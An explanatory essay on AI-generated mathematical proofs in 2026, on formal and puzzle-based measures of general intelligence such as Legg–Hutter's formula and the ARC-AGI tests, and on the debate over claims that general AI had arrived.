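Take a ripple of radius 1, height 1 and thickness δ that moves inwards at speed 1. Its energy stays the same, so when its radius has shrunk to R, its height has grown to about 1/√R. To measure how concentrated the wave is, add up the fourth power of its height over the whole plane, which gives high peaks far more weight than low ones. The fourth power of the height is 1/R², and the ripple's area is proportional to R, so the total grows in proportion to 1/R. It reaches about 1/δ at the centre, where the ripple is as small as it is thick. Averaged over the whole journey, it is only about 1 + ln(1/δ):

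| Thickness δ | Concentration at the peak, compared with the start | Average concentration, compared with the start |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 7.9 |

For waves in a plane, the conjecture is that the average behaves roughly like this for every wave, however it is arranged. If the wave's finest details have size δ, the average over a fixed period would grow more slowly than any power of 1/δ as δ shrinks. In higher dimensions, the measure uses a power other than the fourth.

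One can also think of a wave as a bundle of narrow beams that travel in straight lines. If beams pointing in every direction could share a tiny region, the wave would stay concentrated for a long time. Local smoothing rules this out, so it implies the Kakeya conjecture, which limits how tightly line segments pointing in all directions can be packed. It also implies Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem about waves.

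Mathematicians had already settled parts of this. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026), Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in the plane in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. OpenAI's models then proved local smoothing in every dimension. The key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation, which is not part of the original problem but helps to control its solutions. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October 2026 and a version in Lean the next day.

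OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how, once it had the results, the company asked outside specialists to organise groups that would work out what they mean. On the specialists' advice, OpenAI published the local smoothing proof as the model had written it. The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of papers about the limits of fast algorithms had relied. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to help lead the work of explaining why it is false.

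### The Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional sphere

Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on one line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of this conjecture on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found it while working with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted the proof.

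The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which is the same statement about a large family of related functions. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions an earlier AI proof that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line. Mathematicians had long known only that they lie within 1/2. Because Alpöge is a specialist and worked alongside the model, his contribution is harder to judge than the human contribution to the OpenAI results that came from a single prompt.

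On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exceptions to it. The conjecture held that any space that can be stretched continuously into the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one exception, which is enough to refute the conjecture, and that the accompanying papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many.

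### Whether the proofs are themselves recombinations

In early 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought that AI solutions to Erdős problems mainly came from searching for existing methods and recombining them. This was plausible for many of the problems, which few people had ever worked on. Sometimes a solution needs only someone to notice that a known technique applies. In March, Tao discussed the subject with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to OpenAI's summary, they agreed that AI could solve many neglected problems, but that research at the frontier still depended on human judgement and creativity.

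The unit-distance result in May was harder to describe as clearing up a neglected problem. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay that mocks attempts to play the result down, quotes two mathematicians. In a commentary that OpenAI had asked for, Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the same standard. Daniel Litt called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". But both remarks are about the result's importance, and a recombination of old methods can be important too.

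Some later proofs clearly build on particular earlier work. Kim Morrison was delighted to find that one of OpenAI's two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that this disproof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The other disproof, which has a Lean proof, instead uses mathematical objects called monopoles.

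Other researchers were less pleased. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* complains that a passage in one OpenAI proof closely resembles a section of an uncited ten-year-old paper, and infers that the model learned it in training. The complaint comes from someone who had read little beyond the second page, so it is evidence about that passage, not the main idea. The dispute over Navier–Stokes concerned more recent work. According to Axios, OpenAI began its effort after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two famous problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been doing closely related work with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether the company had rushed to pursue a direction it had learned about from them. In November he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own.

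Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, looked for the new idea in an OpenAI proof in his own field. The theorem concerns players who share entangled quantum particles and must win many copies of a game at once. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* identifies the key step as a particular Uhlmann transformation, which lines up the quantum states in different parts of the argument. Uhlmann's theorem dates from 1976 and is a standard tool in quantum information, so the difficulty lay in finding the right way to use it. Yuen found that the paper introduced this step as if it were obvious, after long passages of routine preparation. He added that the Lean proof gave him no understanding.

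The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof looks more like a new part. But whether it counts as new depends on how finely one divides the argument, as with computer programs, since every proof in Lean breaks down into steps that follow fixed rules. At the level mathematicians usually discuss proofs, human ones also rely heavily on earlier research programmes. Grigori Perelman proved the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 with Ricci flow, a method Richard Hamilton had introduced twenty years earlier for shaping a space into a simpler one. Perelman had to add new ideas where Hamilton's method broke down, and mathematicians don't dismiss his proof because he borrowed its main tool.

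By that standard, Tao's description fits some of the results of 2026 but understates what it took to find them. Specialists had had access to the same earlier papers for years without finding these results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that the unit-distance disproof has already inspired further work in both fields, as Arthur's account of technology would lead one to expect of a successful combination.

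Mathematicians can't yet sort the Riemann proof in this way. Alpöge tried to write a version for human readers, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be his field's "Move 37", after a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. Go players could replay that move, work out why it was good and learn from it. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they can't yet tell which ideas in the proof are new.

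## ARC-AGI and other measures of generality

The proofs of 2026 were all in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so they are weak evidence of how general the models' abilities are. Researchers have tried to measure generality directly, first with formulas and later with puzzles that nobody can prepare for.

### A formula covering every possible task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or other situation in which the agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. They measured an agent's universal intelligence as

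Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count for more.

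Suppose there were only three environments, and compare a specialist that has mastered one of them with a beginner that is mediocre at the other two:

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Beginner's reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very simple | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Simple | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Complex | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist's total is 0.001 and the beginner's is 0.072. Legg and Hutter likewise concluded that, by their measure, a basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded would be more intelligent than the chess machine Deep Blue, because it could exploit simple patterns in many environments.

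The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. But K is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits would change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

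Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. To find K(μ), one would have to show that no shorter program gives the same description, and some shorter programs may run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Veness therefore looked for an approximation that could serve as a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

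### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

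skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to an average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If two systems reach the same skill at a task, but one needed three times as much information in total, that one gets a third of the credit.

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the training examples fails in the test. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. But the next point, −0.1, is also true. A program that copies the label of the nearest known point is longer, but it would have labelled −0.1 correctly. If the simplest rule keeps working, the task has no generalisation difficulty, and a system gets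 no credit for mastering it.

This scheme separates a learner from what it produces. In AlphaZero's case, only the training procedure could count as intelligent, and it learned inefficiently because it needed millions of practice games.

Chollet also rejected the idea of a single scale for all possible agents. He argued that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple program at finding the longest. He proposed comparing machines with people on the kinds of task that people can do. His full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity too, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. As a practical test, he designed a set of puzzles.

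### Puzzles with coloured grids

Each puzzle in this set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows usually about three pairs of grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as the idea that objects persist and can block each other.

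Here is an invented puzzle in the same format, with numbers for colours and 0 for the background:

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
2 0 0 5    0 0 2 5     5 0 0 0    5 0 0 0     0 0 4 0
0 0 0 5 →  0 0 0 5     5 0 3 0 →  5 3 0 0     0 0 0 0 →  ?
0 0 0 5    0 0 0 5     5 0 0 0    5 0 0 0     5 5 5 5
```

The rule "move the coloured cell two places to the right" fits the first example but not the second. Both examples fit the rule that the cell slides towards the wall of 5s until it touches it. In the test the wall is at the bottom, where neither example had one, so the 4 moves down one place:

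```
0 0 0 0
0 0 4 0
5 5 5 5
```

Language models did badly at such puzzles for years. ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by Chollet, runs the tests. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0 percent and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5 percent. In December 2024 an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 75.7 percent. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 percent at a cost of $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the $5 or so that ARC Prize had paid people.

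Chollet attributed o3's result to recombination. He thought earlier language models could only fetch routines they had stored, whereas o3 could combine them into a new program for a new puzzle. He also took the result as proof that progress now depended on new ideas and that enlarging the old models would not have been enough. He was guessing about how o3 worked, and suggested that it used a search somewhat like AlphaZero's. DeepSeek later produced reasoning models without such a search. The comparison with GPT-4o is also imperfect, because OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles.

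ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 for the first set. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent (ARC Prize, 2025). According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 95.8 percent in November.

Part of this rise may come from training on puzzles like those in the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta while working on a puzzle. Those are the right colours, but the prompt had given only numbers and had not mentioned ARC, so the model must have met such puzzles in training. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still generate millions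 of similar puzzles to train it on. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this had helped.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and on each turn presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules, or even the goal. The score for a completed level is

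(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. A small bonus rewards systems that need fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 percent. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10 percent.

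ARC Prize paid members of the public to play, with ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person might well fail at several. The baseline h is a median among only those who completed the level.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
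|---|---|---|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not given | 100% |

The early models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Frogger and wasted moves following the wrong rules. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did. It never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule.

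GPT-6 Astra kept much better track of what it had learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the next steps of its plan.

### The dispute over the harness

A model playing one of these games receives a separate request for each move, and between requests it retains only what the harness passes on. The Decoder reported that in July the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, which summarises old material instead of cutting it off. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level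 under the official harness.

ARC Prize replied that it gave every model the same set-up, with no company-specific settings, to make the comparison fair. There was also disagreement over whether ARC Prize's connection to OpenAI's models lacked features that its connection to Claude already had. If it did, some of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 in July came from the set-up. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning.

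ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning as well, and compacts long conversations. Astra's scores varied far more with the harness than with the setting for how much the model should reason:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
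| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent because the two scores come from different harnesses. Within the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent over the summer, which is still a very large gain.

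The Provider Adapter seems the fairer of the two for a comparison with people, since the human players could remember their earlier moves. It also contains no advice about the games, unlike harnesses written with particular games in mind. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

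### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had predicted that AI systems would still need more actions than people even once they could solve the games.

The comparison counts only actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can do any amount of internal calculation without losing points. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid human players about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed.

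The score also doesn't account for what a player knew beforehand. In Chollet's formula, priors and experience both count against a system, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience gained in the game. In his 2019 paper, Chollet advised against giving such a test to systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. That advice would exclude any language model trained on text about thousands of video games. Astra needed less practice than people to learn the games, but this doesn't show that it learns more efficiently in Chollet's full sense. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that similar efficiency doesn't show that a model and a person have learned the same thing.

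ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it kept that position when others declared Astra to be AGI. It reasons that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and consistent rules, unlike most situations outside a game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had raised a related concern in June, that the ARC tests might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

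### Replacing the test

ARC Prize has released a harder test each time AI systems caught up, and is now considering what the next one should measure. Critics of AI benchmarks would see this as a moving standard. The foundation agrees that the target moves, and says this is because it measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. Chollet did set an end point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

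Much of this method is sound. Teachers write new exam questions each year because pupils can study the old ones, and AI developers can likewise use old puzzles to prepare their systems. The definition behind the tests has changed little since 2019. The foundation also said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean matching human efficiency on unseen games, and it acknowledged that Astra had done so. The newer tests also detect differences that the older ones miss. In October 2026 Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 89.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 61.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

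The weakness is that the designers choose tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, so AI is bound to score badly at every launch. People would score just as badly if the designers chose tasks that AI finds easy and people find hard. A launch score below 1 percent shows some gap between AI and people, but it can't show how far AI is from human ability overall. Chollet's criterion for AGI has the same problem, because failing at a single odd kind of puzzle could keep AI from qualifying indefinitely, however much else it could do.

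How long AI systems took to score highly on each test may be more informative than any one score. o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 about five years after the test's release. AI systems passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months of its release, and on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. The designers tried to make each test harder for AI than the last, so the shrinking intervals are good evidence that AI systems were getting better at unfamiliar tasks of this general type, though weaker evidence of improvement on tasks that do not fit on a grid.

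### A general factor in model scores

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" to mean a proposed single factor underlying performance on different mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed this factor, which he called g, in 1904 after observing that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, using scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks.

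His method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among models. If all the tests rank the models in much the same way, this one number per model reproduces most of the data. When every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For four tests with a correlation of 0.90, this is (1 + 3 × 0.90) / 4, or 92.5 percent. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would be 25 percent.

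More than half the scores in Krakauer's table were missing. To follow the factor over time, he used the 22 models that had results on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
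| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all built larger models and used more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later the companies began to specialise. From September 2024, reasoning models stood out more in hard mathematics than in recalling facts, and the single factor explained less.

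The figure of 64 percent is too uncertain to support this. It comes from four models on four tests, and Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small for a significance test. For the previous period, he randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models 10,000 times, which removes any real connection between the tests. The first component still reached 64 percent or more in about one shuffle in twenty, and with only four models it would do so more often.

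A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the two middle periods, is more reliable. There the share fell from 92 to 77 percent, but reasoning models cannot have caused that fall because they arrived later. Krakauer also showed only that the general factor was significant in each period, not that the difference between periods was. Saturation may have contributed to the fall as well. Once most models score near the maximum on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

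The high shares are also somewhat inflated, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores on different tests rise together. Across the 19 models with results on all five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation, and for 77 percent after Krakauer removed the effect of release date. The usual figure for people is between 40 and 60 percent.

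The share of variation in scores that a general factor explains reflects how models differ from one another, not the range of what any of them can do, so a larger share would not mean that the models were more general. If every model could do every task perfectly, there would be no differences to explain and therefore no factor. Chollet made a similar point about people in 2019, using physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so one could calculate a general fitness factor from their results, but that would not mean a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus.

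## The 2026 claims that general AI has arrived

In February 2026 four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. In September executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia said much the same about a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The academics gave a definition and an argument, so their claim is easier to examine.

### The argument in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) began with a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning that it does well in those fields. It doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass people, nor does it have to be perfect or master everything,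 since no human meets those standards.

Chen and colleagues judged machines by their behaviour, as we judge people, which is also the approach of the other-minds reply to Searle. When someone converses well and solves problems, intelligence explains this better than luck or a good memory. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues accepted that no single test is decisive, but argued that evidence accumulates as a system succeeds at more kinds of task.

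They sorted this evidence into three tiers, which a university article by Erika Johnson summarises:

| Tier | What a system must do | Met by early 2026, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Read, write and converse adequately | Yes |
| Expert | Win Olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, reason competently about creative and practical matters | Yes |
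| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed |

For the first tier, they could cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they picked the real people. They did not require the third tier, because very few people would reach it.

### Bodies, goals, errors and slow learning

Chen and colleagues answered ten objections, including that a language model has no body. They replied that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech and was no less intelligent for it. They added that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, so they thought the demand for a body showed an anthropocentric bias. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* drew comments from several philosophers, including Daniel Story, who noticed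 that their definition of general intelligence is anthropocentric too, since it measures a system against what people can do. If controlling a hand is a cognitive task, the alien may be intelligent without being generally intelligent under that definition. The word "almost" in the definition leaves room for an exception, but each exception makes the definition easier for a language model to meet.

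Another objection is that models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked, and held that intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when circumstances change. The Oracle comparison does not answer him, because it shows at most that something can be intelligent without its own goals, and his objection was about *general* intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, criticizes a similar slip in Chen and colleagues' article, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and concludes that the question itself is the bigger problem.

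Chen and colleagues responded to the charge that models make things up by saying that people also have false memories and state them confidently. That is true, but another commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are unreliable. Such a warning makes errors much less harmful.

Their answer about learning is the weakest of the four. Critics say that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of their skill at chess, but most people would call the faster learner more intelligent, and so would Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

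### Rival explanations

An inference to the best explanation fails if there is a better explanation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, imagined an enormous table of replies to every possible input, much like the book in Schwitzgebel's discussion of the Chinese Room. The table would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. This refutes the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the right behaviour, but it doesn't undermine the inference, because a table that could never exist is not a serious rival explanation of what language models do.

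Maudlin's other argument is stronger. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she knows that many people make convincing imitations. Engineers trained language models to reproduce human writing, so human-sounding writing is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a stranger. This argument applies better to conversation than to a correct answer to a new mathematical problem, since an imitation of a proof would normally contain a mistake.

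Vannacci (2026) argued in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that statistical optimisation of token prediction explains a language model's behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. Engineers know that language models work this way, he wrote, whereas nobody fully understands how brains produce thought. He would accept that a system has general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

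That condition is too strict. A machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour, so no machine could meet the condition, even though Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. By the same rule, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience fully explained their behaviour. "It predicts tokens" also describes only what training rewards, not how a particular network gets from a question to the right answer. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, said of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

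### Benchmarks and flexibility

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that Chen and colleagues had mistaken high scores for general intelligence. Benchmarks isolate particular skills, and developers can train for them. The chatbot Eugene Goostman had reportedly passed the Turing test years before by exploiting its judges’ gullibility. The three wrote that AGI had originally meant flexibility, reliability and the ability to cope with new situations, and that other people had later weakened the term by defining it through benchmarks or economic value.

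They also argued that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even in pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and human evaluators often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often withheld judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

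The experiment with news sources is good evidence of a real fault, but the researchers found the difference through behaviour, by giving both groups harder cases rather than looking inside the models. More testing would also reveal the pigeons' limits. Both examples therefore support wider tests more than they support the claim that behaviour cannot show intelligence.

The historical argument is also doubtful. Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known use of the phrase, was about replacing people in industrial and military jobs, so the economic meaning is not a recent corruption. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition as the proper standard, but that formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how it earns them, so it is as purely behavioural as anything in the *Nature* article.

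As evidence, they wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning and that the solutions to Erdős problems mostly recombined existing techniques. After the proofs of the following months, the first claim no longer held and the second was much harder to defend. Their economic evidence included a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, but this forecast concerns the economy and doesn't measure what models can do.

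### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is better evidence on whether high scores carry over to ordinary work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including architectural drawings, video animation, games and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours and cost a little over $600. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

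The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Three months earlier, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, one of the achievements in Chen and colleagues' expert tier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were therefore right that success on tests like the Olympiad was a poor guide to success on projects like these.

The gap then narrowed quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, more than 16 times the best result of a year before. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent. Such a rapid rise is hard to reconcile with the view that the earlier failures came from a permanent limit of language models.

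How good a score of 41.3 percent is depends on whom the model is compared with. Clients compare it with the specialist they would otherwise have hired, and by that standard it fails more often than not. But hardly any freelancer could design a building, animate a film and program a game to professional standard, so the model is already unusually versatile compared with one person. Chen and colleagues compare it with an individual, while most of their critics have the whole workforce in mind.

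The index also leaves out work that requires talking to a client, joining a team or handling physical objects, so even a perfect score would cover only part of what people do for a living.

### The declarations about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Fried also reports that Astra was built to work directly inside other software, and that in a demonstration it formatted a contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Brockman was not making a formal announcement. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

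Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had supplied more than 100,000 of the chips that trained Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more in the same post. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration that year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents.

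Supporters and critics responded immediately. Fortune (2026) quotes the head of a cryptocurrency company, who called Huang the "most credible referee", and Marcus, who asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly had one, which is a reason to give his word little weight as evidence but does not make his statement false. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports Marcus's other complaint, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". This is the more serious fault, because nobody can check a claim that has neither.

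Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) asked two Australian specialists. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if researchers could not find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but his standard was matching *all* human cognitive abilities, which no individual human does. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports a slightly different conclusion, that the question has no answer until somebody settles the definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

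### Tests that researchers had already proposed

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which organises the main academic conference on AGI, compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that there was no generally accepted test and that neither Brockman nor Huang had named one. The proposals include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. In the Coffee Test, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, a machine must do the jobs that people are paid for.

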